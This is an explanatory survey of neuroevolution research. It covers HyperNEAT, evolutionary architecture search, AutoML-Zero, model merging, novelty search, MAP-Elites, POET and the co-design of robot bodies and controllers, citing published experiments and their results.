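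Gauci and Stanley evolved networks to evaluate checkers positions and had them play against a fixed, hand-written program. They ran each method 20 times for up to 200 generations. HyperNEAT found a winner in 8.2 generations on average. A version of NEAT with extra inputs that grouped neighboring squares took 57.85. Plain NEAT never won, and neither did a version that evolved each weight of HyperNEAT's layout separately, so the layout alone can't explain the result. The network that coped best when the opponent sometimes played its second-best move had 3,979 connections, generated by a CPPN with 84. The experiment tested encodings and didn't aim for strong checkers play. The designers also supplied an important hint by arranging the input units like the squares of a board.

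HyperNEAT can produce very large networks. In *A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks* (2009), Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci evolved some with over eight million connections for a visual task. But it works less well on irregular problems. In *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity* (2011), Clune, Stanley and colleagues tested it on problems that varied in regularity. In the simplest of their three tests, evolution had to reproduce the weights of a target network, which ranged from fully patterned to fully random. HyperNEAT's lead over direct encodings grew as problems became more regular, and its performance fell on irregular ones because it can't easily make one connection an exception to the pattern. The researchers therefore built a hybrid in which a direct encoding modifies the pattern HyperNEAT produces. The hybrid matched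 HyperNEAT on regular problems and beat it on problems with some irregularity.

On some tasks, generating a network from a pattern is unnecessary. Alcaraz-Herrera, Balaz and colleagues (2025), in *NEAT and HyperNEAT Based Design for Soft Actuator Controllers*, evolved controllers for simulated soft actuators, flexible parts that might one day steer a drug-delivery catheter. The score was how far the actuator bent upwards. NEAT and HyperNEAT both used pattern-producing networks, but HyperNEAT used them to build another network that controlled the actuator. NEAT performed better in every scenario and produced simpler networks.

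### Searching for image classifiers

By the late 2010s, researchers mostly trained the weights by gradient descent and used evolution only to design the layout. They measured a layout's fitness by its accuracy after a period of training. Each evaluation therefore took a lot of computation, and its result was somewhat random because the same layout can score differently when trained again.

Esteban Real and colleagues at Google dealt with this randomness in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2019) by adding an ageing rule to tournament selection. Their program keeps 100 layouts. At each step it picks 25 at random, copies the best of them with one small mutation, trains the copy and adds it to the population. It then removes the oldest layout, whatever its score. If the program removed the worst layout instead, one with a lucky score could stay indefinitely and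 keep producing offspring. With the ageing rule, every layout is removed after 100 steps, so a good design can last longer only through descendants that score well when trained from scratch.

An evolutionary search trained 20,000 networks on small images and took about a week on 450 GPUs. After the team scaled it up, the best-known result, AmoebaNet-A, reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories of photographs, which was a record at the time. At equal size, it was comparable to networks found by other search methods. In a controlled comparison, evolution found good layouts sooner than reinforcement learning, and both beat random search.

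But people had already done much of the designing. The search covered only the wiring of two small modules, using a short menu of operations already known to work on images, and a fixed plan determined how copies of the modules would be stacked. Even a random layout can be quite good in a space like that. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tried random search in the similar space used by DARTS, a leading gradient-based method, and saved computation by letting all candidates share one set of weights. Random search produced a network with an error rate of 2.85% on the small-image test CIFAR-10, compared with 2.76% for DARTS. On a language-modeling test, it gave the best result any architecture search had achieved. Li and Talwalkar didn't rerun AmoebaNet, and Real's own comparison indicates that selection does add something.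 But a good score from such a search is weak evidence for the search algorithm unless it is compared with random search in the same space and with the same computing budget.

### Evolving the way a network learns

Evolution can also design the rule by which weights change while a network is in use. Elias Najarro and Sebastian Risi did this in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks* (2020). Each connection between units $i$ and $j$ has its own rule,

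$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(A\,o_i o_j + B\,o_i + C\,o_j + D),$$

where $o_i$ and $o_j$ are the outputs of the two units. An evolution strategy sets the coefficients and never the weights, which start at random values in every trial. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk this way within a single trial. It also coped with a damaged leg that it hadn't met during evolution, whereas a network with fixed evolved weights did not.

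The form of that rule was still a human choice. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real and colleagues tried to remove such choices by evolving whole learning algorithms as computer programs. A program has three parts. One sets up the memory, one makes a prediction from an example, and one runs after the program has been given the right answer. All three start empty, and mutation inserts, deletes and alters instructions such as adding two numbers or multiplying a vector by a matrix. There is no instruction for a neural network or a gradient. To learn a linear relationship, for example, evolution has to assemble something equivalent to

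$$\text{predict } \hat{y} = w\cdot x, \qquad \text{then } w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y-\hat{y})\,x,$$

which is gradient descent on the squared error, written out step by step.

The search found this, and on harder problems it found two-layer networks trained by backpropagation. When the researchers evolved programs to distinguish pairs of image categories, the search also rediscovered several techniques, including adding noise to the inputs, normalizing the gradient and averaging the weights over time. The best program classified 84.1% of test images correctly, compared with 82.2% for a standard two-layer network and 77.7% for a linear classifier. Random search did worse than evolution here too, and the gap widened as the tasks got harder. Good candidates were far rarer in this space than in those used for architecture search, so selection made more difference.

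The instructions inside the program can fairly be described as evolved "from scratch", but the designers supplied the rest. They decided that the program would learn from one example at a time, that it would get the right answer after each prediction, and that matrix multiplication would be a single instruction. They also chose the tasks and the score, and kept the tasks small enough to test enormous numbers of programs. Some of the more striking adaptations, such as a dropout-like technique (randomly silencing units) when data was scarce, came from runs that started with a working neural network. AutoML-Zero rediscovered known techniques on a small scale, and its best programs were far from competitive with the image classifiers of 2020.

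### Merging trained models

Another approach recombines existing models, leaving learning and most of the structure unchanged. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2025), Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, combined a Japanese language model with two English models specialized in mathematics. Their genome listed the proportions in which to mix the models' weights at each layer, and it was short enough for CMA-ES to evolve. Fitness was accuracy on mathematics problems in Japanese.

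On a separate set of such problems, the three original models scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%, and the merged model scored 52.0%. A second kind of recipe, which chooses the route that data takes through the layers of the different models, scored 36.4% by itself. Applying it on top of the first raised the score to 55.2%.

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally ruin both, because of the competing conventions problem. It worked here because all three models were fine-tuned from the same base model, Mistral 7B, so each weight had the same origin in all three. NEAT needs innovation numbers to track this correspondence, which the merged models had from the start. The method takes little compute because it combines abilities that the parent models have already learned by gradient descent, but it therefore needs suitable parents.

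João Abrantes and colleagues, also at Sakana AI, made merging more like ordinary crossover in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025). Their algorithm evolves where to cut the models as well as the proportions in which to mix them. On handwritten-digit recognition, a very easy task by current standards, it can start from random networks and evolve a classifier about as good as one from CMA-ES, with less computation.

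### Recent architectures and learning rules

Researchers have since applied architecture search to language models. *STAR* (2025), by Armin Thomas and colleagues at Liquid AI, encodes a model as a string of numbers that specify the type of each processing unit and how the units connect or share parts. An evolutionary algorithm scores the candidates on prediction quality and size, including the memory they need while generating text. The evolved designs balanced quality and size better than hand-designed hybrids and well-tuned Transformers, the standard design for language models. As with AmoebaNet, people chose which types of unit the search could use.

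Gradient descent has become a strong competitor to evolution for designing learning rules. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind represented the learning rule as a neural network and used gradients to improve it, based on how well agents trained with it performed. The resulting rule beat existing hand-designed ones on Atari games. When a rule can be written as a smooth function with adjustable weights, gradient descent has the same advantage over evolution as it does in training an ordinary network.

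A rule written as code has no gradient to follow, and since 2025 researchers have often had a language model propose the changes, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) applied this approach in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* to learned optimizers, in which a neural network adjusts the settings of an evolutionary algorithm while it runs. One language-model agent edits the code for the whole system, including the network, its training procedure and the algorithm it controls. Another revises the instructions that both agents follow. After each edit, the program briefly trains the new version, tests it, and adds it to a tree of versions from which later edits can branch.

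Yu and colleagues started from a deliberately naive template and ran 100 such steps. They report a "performance leap" of 121.7%, 114.7% and 104.3% over the best existing methods on three kinds of optimization problem. These figures are probably ratios, which would make the largest gain about a fifth and the smallest about 4%. The template was a complete, working project with its own training and testing code, and the language model had presumably learned about many published optimizers during pretraining. AutoML-Zero, by contrast, had to assemble even a linear model from single instructions.

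## Why keep candidates that are different but not better?

NEAT protects new structures for a while, but within each species it still selects the highest scorers. This selection can fail on a *deceptive* problem, where changes that raise the score lead away from the solution.

Suppose a robot must drive through a maze to a goal 10 meters north of its starting point, and its fitness is 10 minus its final distance from the goal in meters. A corridor runs north from the start but ends at a wall 2 meters short of the goal. The real route starts south and goes around the walls. A robot that drives to the end of the corridor scores 8. A robot that has learned only the first 5 meters of the real route stops 15 meters from the goal and scores −5, so selection discards it.

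A fitness function based on the distance along the real route would fix this. The designer can write one for a maze because the route is visible from above, but nobody has a similar map of the steps by which a robot learns to walk.

### Rewarding novelty

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, dropped the fitness score altogether. Their *novelty search* rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. The experimenter first chooses a *behavior descriptor*, a list of numbers that summarizes what the candidate did. In the maze, this is the robot's final position. A candidate's score is its mean distance from the $k$ nearest other behaviors, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$:

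$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

These neighbors come from the current population and from an archive, which stores behaviors that were highly novel when they first appeared. The archive discourages the population from returning to behaviors it has already explored.

In the maze above, suppose the start is at (0, 0), the goal is at (0, 10), and earlier robots ended at (0, 0), (0, 7), (0, 8) and (1, 8). With $k=2$ and straight-line distance, a new robot that stops at (1, 7) is 1 meter from each of its two nearest neighbors, so its novelty is 1. A robot that stops at (0, −5) is 5 and 12 meters from its two nearest neighbors, so its novelty is 8.5. Selecting for novelty makes this second robot the more likely parent, even though it has the worst fitness.

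Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with the same settings under three kinds of selection, 40 times each on two mazes. The program still checked whether a robot had reached the goal, but only to decide when to stop.

| Selection by | Medium maze, runs solved | Medium maze, average evaluations | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| Fitness | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
| Random choice | 21 | not reported | 4 |

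On the hard maze, selecting for fitness was no better than selecting at random. Novelty search also doesn't have to try every possible network, because many networks make the robot stop in the same place. Once robots have stopped in all the easily reached places, later robots can only reach a new place by steering around walls.

The researchers built the mazes to be deceptive, so their second test, on a simulated two-legged robot, is more informative. The robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as possible, and its only sensors detected whether each foot was touching the ground. The descriptor was the position of its center of mass, sampled once a second. At first nearly every robot falls over. A fitness function can reward the robot that falls the farthest, which is unlikely to lead to walking. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling, and once these run out, a robot has to stay upright to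 do anything new.

Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 meters on average, compared with 2.88 for fitness-based search. The longest walk was 13.7 meters with novelty search and 6.8 with fitness-based search. More than 40% of the fitness-based runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. The average gain is much smaller than in the maze. Researchers usually make this task easier by building in symmetry or a walking rhythm, which Lehman and Stanley deliberately left out. They also warn against concluding that novelty search is simply "better".

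### MAP-Elites: the best of each kind

Novelty search doesn't try to improve a behavior after finding it. *Quality-diversity search* does, by looking for the best candidate of each of many kinds. The simplest such algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in full. The user chooses a few features and divides each one into ranges, which gives a grid of cells. The algorithm places some random candidates in the grid and then repeats three steps:

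1. Pick a filled cell at random and make a mutated copy of its occupant.
2. Measure the copy's features, which determine its cell, and its fitness.
3. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy is fitter than the occupant. Otherwise discard it.

The grid serves as both population and archive. To compare algorithms that fill such grids, researchers use the *QD-score*, which adds up the fitness of all the occupants. In the notation of Chen and Cheng (2026), in *GAE*, where $\mathcal{A}[c]$ is the occupant of cell $c$ and $f$ is its fitness,

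$$\text{QD}(\mathcal{A}) = \sum_{c\,:\,\mathcal{A}[c]\neq\emptyset} f(\mathcal{A}[c]).$$

As long as no fitness is negative, the score can't fall during a run. It rises when the algorithm fills a new cell or improves an old one. Here is a run on walking robots, with two height ranges, three weight ranges, and speed as fitness.

| Step | Parent | Offspring's cell | Speed | Result | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
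| 1 | none (random) | short, light | 3 | fills the cell | 3 |
| 2 | none (random) | tall, heavy | 1 | fills the cell | 4 |
| 3 | short, light | short, medium | 2 | fills the cell | 6 |
| 4 | short, light | short, light | 2 | too slow, discarded | 6 |
| 5 | short, medium | tall, medium | 4 | fills the cell | 10 |
| 6 | tall, medium | tall, heavy | 5 | replaces the robot from step 2 | 14 |
| 7 | tall, medium | short, light | 6 | replaces the robot from step 1 | 17 |

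The grid now looks like this:

| | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 2 | empty |
| Tall | empty | 4 | 5 |

The fastest robot descends from the first one through steps 3 and 5. The robot from step 3 was slower than its parent, so a search that kept only the fastest robot would have discarded it. Researchers call such intermediate candidates *stepping stones*.

Mouret and Clune found lineages like this in an experiment on small networks that had to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel retina. Most of the elites they examined had parents from nearby cells, but the four complete lineages they traced passed through many regions of the grid. MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with the same number of evaluations. It also found a better single network, even though the ordinary algorithm searched only for the best network. Mouret and Clune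 describe these data as preliminary.

A grid of good alternatives can be useful in itself, for example when a damaged six-legged robot needs another way to walk. Some software agents that rewrite their own code also branch from archived versions, including ones that aren't the best so far.

A new candidate can take an occupied cell only by beating the occupant. Chen and Cheng, who evolve programs with a language model, point out that a program that almost beats the occupant is still thrown away, along with any good parts it contains. *Quality Diversity* (2016) includes a variant that gives each cell a second place, which a less fit candidate has a 30% chance of taking.

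### POET: evolving the problems as well

Novelty search in a fixed maze eventually runs out of interesting places to reach. Wang, Lehman and colleagues therefore evolved the environments too in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019). Their agents are neural networks that control a simulated two-legged walker like the one in the first section. Each environment's genome sets the sizes of its gaps, stumps and stairs and the roughness of its ground.

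POET starts with one randomly initialized agent on flat ground, then repeats three steps. First, it mutates environments whose agents score at least 200. It keeps a new environment only if its starting agent scores between 50 and 300, so that the course is neither too hard nor too easy, and gives priority to the most novel of these. Second, it trains each agent in its own environment, using the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues. Third, it occasionally tests agents in one another's environments, and if an agent from another environment does better than the current one, a copy of it replaces the current agent. The researchers kept up to 20 environments active, removing the oldest to make room for new ones.

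Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained new agents on them directly with the same evolution strategy. An agent solves a course if it reaches the end with a score of at least 230. The best scores from five runs were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. Agents lost 100 points for falling, so they had learned to stop in front of obstacles. One agent slowly lowered a foot into the first gap and balanced there until time ran out.

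A gradual curriculum, which began with flat ground and increased the obstacles towards the target course, did better. With as many training steps as POET had used along the target's line of ancestry, it often solved courses at the lowest of three difficulty levels but failed on the two higher ones. That count leaves out POET's training on branches that didn't contribute to the solution, and a complete POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Wang and colleagues also picked the test courses from those POET had already solved, and they say that POET can't guarantee a solution to a course chosen in advance.

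Transfer between environments was essential. When the researchers switched it off for three runs, POET solved none of the courses at the highest level. In one run with transfer, an agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. A copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps, where it stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred the upright agent back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching agent after the same amount of training. A person designing a curriculum would probably not add stumps to improve walking on flat ground.

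An *open-ended* process is one that could go on producing new things indefinitely. POET works towards this, but its environments consist of a few kinds of obstacle, each with a maximum size. Its successor, *Enhanced POET* (2020), also says that the original still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimization.

### AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, who worked on both MAP-Elites and POET, places this research in a much larger program. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasts two routes to general AI, which he roughly defines as AI as smart as humans or smarter. On the manual route, researchers discover the necessary components one by one and then have to fit dozens or hundreds of them together. An *AI-generating algorithm* would instead learn as much as possible by itself, starting from something simple. He thinks it would need three "pillars":

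- a method that learns network architectures;
- a method that learns the learning algorithms;
- a method that generates suitable environments to learn in.

Architecture search belongs to the first pillar and evolved learning rules to the second. Clune considers the third pillar the hardest and least studied. He mentions a first step by his own group, presumably POET.

One of Clune's arguments is historical. In computer vision, for example, researchers first wrote whole systems by hand, then only the feature detectors, and from about 2012 let networks learn everything. He expects the same to happen to the design of learning systems. He also argues that this route can work because natural evolution produced human intelligence from simple replicators. But as he acknowledges, evolution used an enormous amount of computation, and nobody knows how much of it an algorithm could skip. He thought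 the automatic route was more likely to reach human-level intelligence first, though with high uncertainty.

Work on all three pillars so far gives this forecast only limited support. AmoebaNet, AutoML-Zero and POET all searched spaces that people had defined.

### Who decides what counts as different?

Novelty is a useful guide only if doing something new requires a robot to learn something. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from their hard maze, so a robot could reach a new place by driving into the open in a slightly different direction. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and fitness-based search solved it in 2. Mouret and Clune state more generally that novelty search works poorly in very large behavior spaces.

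The trouble probably comes from having many easy but useless ways to be different, rather than from the number of dimensions. Lehman and Stanley also recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, which gives a descriptor of 400 numbers, and novelty search still solved the enclosed maze without a significant loss of speed. The walls still restricted where the robot could go. One remedy is a minimal criterion that a candidate must meet before its novelty counts, like POET's requirement that a new course be neither too hard nor too easy. Dimensions are a more direct problem for MAP-Elites, since a grid with ten ranges per feature has 100 cells for two features and a million for six.

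A person still chooses the descriptor, and the choice can decide whether the search succeeds. When Lehman and Stanley used the fitness score itself as the descriptor, robots at opposite ends of the maze counted as identical if they were equally far from the goal, and only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. *Quality Diversity* distinguishes descriptors that are *aligned* with quality from those that are not. The robot's final position is aligned, because a robot that keeps stopping in new places will eventually reach the goal. The direction it mostly faces during each part of its run is not, because a robot can try every combination of directions without getting near the goal.

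People often want this unaligned kind of variety. They may want walkers with different numbers of legs, for instance, although seeking such variety doesn't by itself produce better walkers. *Quality Diversity* therefore used two descriptors at once, one to get through the maze and the other to collect the desired variety, which overcame some of the difficulty. A method called AURORA instead learns the descriptor from data, though people still have to choose the data and how to learn from it.

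People also still need a goal to decide which results are worth having. As Lehman and Stanley note, novelty search could keep producing robots that stop at slightly different points in the maze forever, and people would soon lose interest. MAP-Elites needs a fitness function to choose between two candidates for a cell, and POET rewards walking forward. Lehman and Stanley's argument still holds, because it is about how to guide a search, and people can use a goal to pick out the useful results afterwards.

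### Asking a foundation model what is interesting

It is hard to write a formula that separates interesting novelty from trivial novelty. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, instead used a foundation model, reasoning that such models are trained on a lot of writing about what people find interesting or boring. The model helps choose an agent's next task, which must be both learnable and interesting. This worked better than choosing tasks at random or only those on which the agent was making progress.

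*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines a system as open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable to an observer. A stream of new aircraft designs can be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn anything from them. If the observer is a foundation model, its judgments depend on human taste because it is trained on human writing. Using one therefore departs from Clune's idea of starting from scratch.

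It then matters how well the model's judgments of what is interesting match people's. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) compares judgments of images by OpenAI's GPT-4o with people's, and reports both agreement and divergence. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) ran a more detailed test on Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. He asked a language model to rate how significant each theorem would seem to mathematicians, and compared its ratings with the theorems that people had singled out, for example by marking them as the main results of a file. As an alternative to the language model, he fitted a simple weighted sum of measurable features, such as the length of the proof and the range of subfields it draws on.

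| Ranking by | Pairs in which the marked theorem ranks higher |
|---|---|
| Chance | 50% |
| Language model, shown the statement only | 75.9% |
| Weighted features | 78.3% |
| Both combined | 81.3% |

When the language model was also given the proof, it did about as well as the features, and better at picking out theorems on curated lists. Gangloff attributes this advantage to the model's knowledge of the results that people teach and survey. That knowledge probably helps less in judging an entirely new result.

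Even an accurate judgment that a result is interesting doesn't establish that it is correct. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026), a paper on automated data analysis, therefore has a language model score each claim separately on how well the evidence supports it and how much it adds to a basic first analysis.

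## Can a robot's body be evolved with its controller?

POET changed the obstacle course and the controller, but all its walkers had the same body. Engineers usually design a robot's body first and then look for a controller to drive it, whereas *co-design* searches over the two together. In *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents*, a survey of the field, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the problem as one search inside another:

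$$b^* = \arg\max_b\, R\big(b, c^*(b)\big), \qquad c^*(b) = \arg\max_c\, R(b, c)$$

Here $b$ is a body, $c$ is a controller, and $R$ is the score they get together. The inner search finds the best controller for a given body. The outer search compares bodies, each with its own best controller. The inner search takes a lot of computation, so in practice every method cuts it short somehow.

Co-design is attractive because a good body can do part of the controller's work. The extreme case is the passive dynamic walker, a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a gentle slope without any software. It can do little else, though, and more versatile bodies often need more complex controllers.

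### Writing a body down as data

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims used a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows, as the genome. Each node describes a kind of body part, including its size and joint. Each arrow specifies where to attach the next part, at what angle and scale, and whether to mirror it. An arrow can also lead back to its own node, which repeats the part up to a set limit. Suppose a node called "segment" has a length of 10, an arrow to itself with a scale of 0.8, and a limit of four. The computer then builds a tapering spine with segments 10, 8, 6.4 and 5.12 long. If the segment node also has two arrows to a "leg" node, one of them mirrored, the two nodes describe a creature with eight legs, and a mutation in the leg node changes all eight.

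Sims also put part of the controller inside each node, as a small network of sensors, neurons and muscles, so a new leg came with its own control circuit. He typically evolved 300 creatures for 50 to 100 generations and kept the best fifth each generation. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on a supercomputer with 32 processors. Each run selected for swimming, walking, jumping or following a light. Some swimmers paddled with flippers and others wriggled like snakes, but all the creatures existed only in simulation.

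Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack built some of the robots they evolved. The genome in their *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000) has four lists. The first contains points in space, and the second contains the bars that join them, each with a length and stiffness. The third contains neurons, and the fourth connects neurons to the bars they lengthen or shorten. The population began as 200 machines with no bars or neurons and evolved for 300 to 600 generations. Fitness was the distance a machine's center of mass moved in 12 cycles of its controller. A 3D printer then made three of the designs, and people snapped in the motors.

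| Design | Distance in simulation (cm) | Distance on the floor (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 |

The second column is adjusted for the printed robots' smaller size. The tetrahedron was the slowest of the three in simulation but the fastest on the floor, because the other two robots' limbs slipped.

Like NEAT's list of connections, a list of bars can't express repetition. A grammar is an indirect encoding that stores rules for building the body. For example, the rule "replace *spine* with a segment, a pair of legs and another *spine*" produces four pairs of legs when applied four times and ten when applied ten times. In 2001 Gregory Hornby and Pollack evolved creatures built by rules of this kind.

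The fourth approach fills a grid with small blocks of material, called *voxels*. A pattern-producing network, like the one in HyperNEAT, takes the coordinates of each voxel and outputs whether it is empty and what it is made of. Nick Cheney and colleagues used this method in *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), on a grid of 10 × 10 × 10 voxels with four materials. Two were passive, one soft and one stiff. The other two acted as muscle, one expanding while the other contracted, in a fixed rhythm. The robot had no separate controller, and its gait depended entirely on where evolution placed the muscle. Bodies from the pattern-producing network moved much better than those from a genome that listed every voxel separately.

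### Bodies that learn quickly

In these experiments the controller evolved with the body or was built into it. Agrim Gupta and colleagues at Stanford evolved only the body in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (2021). Each simulated animal has up to ten limbs, which allows about $10^{18}$ body plans. Each new animal starts with a random controller and trains by reinforcement learning for 5 million steps. Its score at the end of training is its fitness. The program compares animals in groups of four, adds a mutated child of the winner, and removes the oldest animals from the population. The child inherits its parent's body, with the mutation, but nothing the parent learned.

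A run started with 576 animals and trained about 4,000 over roughly ten generations, or 20 billion simulated steps. It took under 16 hours on 1,152 processors. The researchers did runs on flat ground, on hilly terrain, and on hilly terrain where the animal also had to move a box. They then trained the best bodies from scratch on eight new tasks. On seven of them, the bodies that had evolved on hilly terrain with a box did better than those from flat ground.

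Later generations also learned faster, and the average training time needed to reach a fixed score fell by half over ten generations. In one lineage, an eighth-generation body matched the final score of its first-generation ancestor in a fifth of the time. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as a *Baldwin effect*, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in the 1890s that evolution can make a skill easier to acquire even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. The evolved bodies were also more stable and used energy more efficiently, which may explain why they were easier to control.

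The researchers stress that fitness didn't explicitly reward fast learning. However, training stopped after 5 million steps, so a body that needed 20 million to perform well would have scored badly. A body that ends up better will also usually reach an earlier body's score sooner. Selection on the final score clearly produced bodies that were easier to train, but it is harder to tell how much of the gain was in learning speed itself.

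### Evolution Gym

Researchers found co-design methods hard to compare because each group had its own simulator and tasks. Jagdeep Bhatia and colleagues at MIT released *Evolution Gym* (2021) as a common benchmark. Its robots are two-dimensional and made of voxels, usually on a 5 × 5 grid. Each cell can be empty, rigid, soft, or an actuator that stretches and shrinks either horizontally or vertically. A 5 × 5 grid allows $5^{25}$ designs, about $3 \times 10^{17}$, though many are disconnected or can't move. The benchmark has more than 30 tasks, such as walking, climbing, throwing a box and catching one.

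Its baseline methods search over bodies in an outer loop and train a controller for each one by reinforcement learning. They found bodies that beat hand-designed ones on some tasks, but they failed on the hardest tasks. Difficulty varies a lot between tasks. In *Beyond Task Reward*, Zhang (2026) reports that a hand-designed body scored 7.7 on walking but only 0.10 on climbing with the same amount of training.

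### A new body with an old controller

When the controller evolves along with the body, a child with a mutated body inherits a controller tuned to its parent's body. Suppose a short-legged robot scores 5. One of its children has a longer leg and could reach 8 with a suitable controller, but with the inherited one it trips and scores 2. Selection discards the child because 2 is less than 5. In the notation above, it compares $R(b', c)$ with $R(b, c)$ when it should compare the scores that the two bodies could reach.

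In *On the Difficulty of Co-Optimizing Morphology and Control in Evolved Virtual Creatures* (2016), Cheney and colleagues found that the bodies in their simulations stopped changing early, while the controllers went on improving. They argued that a controller can only act through the body, so changing the body changes the effect of every command, whereas a mutated controller still has the same body to work with. In 2018 they proposed *morphological innovation protection*, which temporarily reduces the competition that a robot with a new body faces, so that its controller can adapt. NEAT divides its population into species to protect new network structure for the same reason. In the 2018 tests, protection let fitness improve for longer, and runs with different starting points more often arrived at similar, good bodies.

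Earlier work couldn't directly measure how many good bodies selection discarded, because nobody knew how good those bodies could have become. Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, chose a design space small enough to test completely. A 3 × 3 grid in Evolution Gym allows 1,305,840 bodies with at least three actuators. They evolved a controller for each body for 300 generations to cross flat ground, and recorded the best score as an estimate of the body's potential. A robot that doesn't move scores −5, and one that just reaches the end in time scores about 1.

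They then ran three co-design algorithms 100 times each, for 10,000 generations per run. The algorithms were MAP-Elites, innovation protection and *age-fitness Pareto optimization*, in which a candidate can displace another only by scoring higher after less optimization time. Half of the mutations changed one voxel of the body and half changed the controller. A body counted as near-optimal if its potential was in the top 30% of the range of scores.

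| Algorithm | Runs that found a near-optimal body | Runs whose best body had no better neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| Age-fitness Pareto | 17 of 100 | 22 of 100 |
| MAP-Elites | 22 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Innovation protection | 13 of 100 | 43 of 100 |

Even with MAP-Elites, 38 runs ended at a body that changing a single voxel could have improved. During the runs, all three algorithms regularly discarded children with more potential than the robots they kept. Innovation protection had the lowest success rate but found the best robot of the experiment. The version tested here protected every child with a changed body, while the original protected only those whose bodies had changed by more than a threshold, which may explain some of the difference.

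As a control, Mertan and Cheney evolved bodies alone and looked up each one's potential in their records. This search found near-optimal bodies consistently with a population of 10 and 1,000 generations. The landscape of bodies is therefore fairly easy to climb when the scores are accurate. (The control itself was cheap only because the controller training had already been done.)

The original map underestimated the potential of at least 94,201 bodies. The long co-design runs found better controllers for them than the original 300 generations had, and the highest known score rose from 2.35 to 5.87. The threshold for a near-optimal body is 2.53, above every score on the original map. All 308 near-optimal bodies therefore qualified only because of the extra optimization, and others may have been missed. This makes the success rates in the table hard to interpret in absolute terms. The evidence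 that selection undervalues new bodies is stronger, because the recorded potentials are lower bounds and a discarded body may have been even better than recorded.

Among the top 1% of bodies, the ranking early in training had almost no relation to the final ranking. An algorithm therefore starts by choosing between promising bodies more or less at random. The bodies it chooses get further controller training, which gives them a lead over bodies that appear later. Mertan and Cheney compare this to the advantage of the first company in a new market.

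Changing the body during the search can also help. The best controllers for the five highest-scoring bodies all came from co-design runs. Mertan and Cheney fixed each of these bodies and evolved only the controller, ten times per body. For two of the five, they estimated that such a run had less than a 1% chance of matching the co-designed score. The successful controllers had passed through a series of different bodies, much as POET's best flat-ground walker had first learned to step over stumps on another course. The researchers consider this result preliminary because they had 300 co-design runs in which to find good examples.

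### Giving new bodies a fairer trial

The most direct solution is to train a new controller for every body before judging it, as Gupta and colleagues did. But this takes a lot of computation, and a fixed training budget still favors bodies whose controllers learn quickly. Starting from scratch also loses any benefit from passing a controller through several bodies. A compromise is to start each child with its parent's controller and train it further. This is called *Lamarckian* inheritance because offspring inherit what their parents learned.

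It is difficult for a child robot to inherit an ordinary neural network from its parent, because adding a voxel changes the number and meaning of the network's inputs and outputs. *Evolving Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph network instead. Each position sensor on the robot is a node, and neighboring nodes exchange information through shared weights. The network averages the results into a fixed-length list, and a few ordinary layers use that list to calculate the actuator commands. After a body mutation, the child can keep nearly all of its parent's weights, and only the output weights for new actuators start at random.

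On Evolution Gym's throwing task, the two versions of this method scored 6.26 and 6.08 in runs with the same random seed. An ordinary network scored 3.27 with inheritance and 3.35 without it. In this example, inheritance didn't help a network that the mutation had disrupted. The test was small, with three runs per method across four tasks, and most methods ended up with broadly similar bodies whichever controller they used.

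In *Bridging Body and Brain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026) connect the body and controller more closely. They feed a short list of numbers, called a Morphogene, into both the network that designs the body and the one that controls it, so when the list changes, the controller immediately receives information about the new body. Across 12 sets of tasks and designs, they report scores 69% higher on average than those of earlier methods and 2.5 times faster convergence, with less than 4% extra running time.

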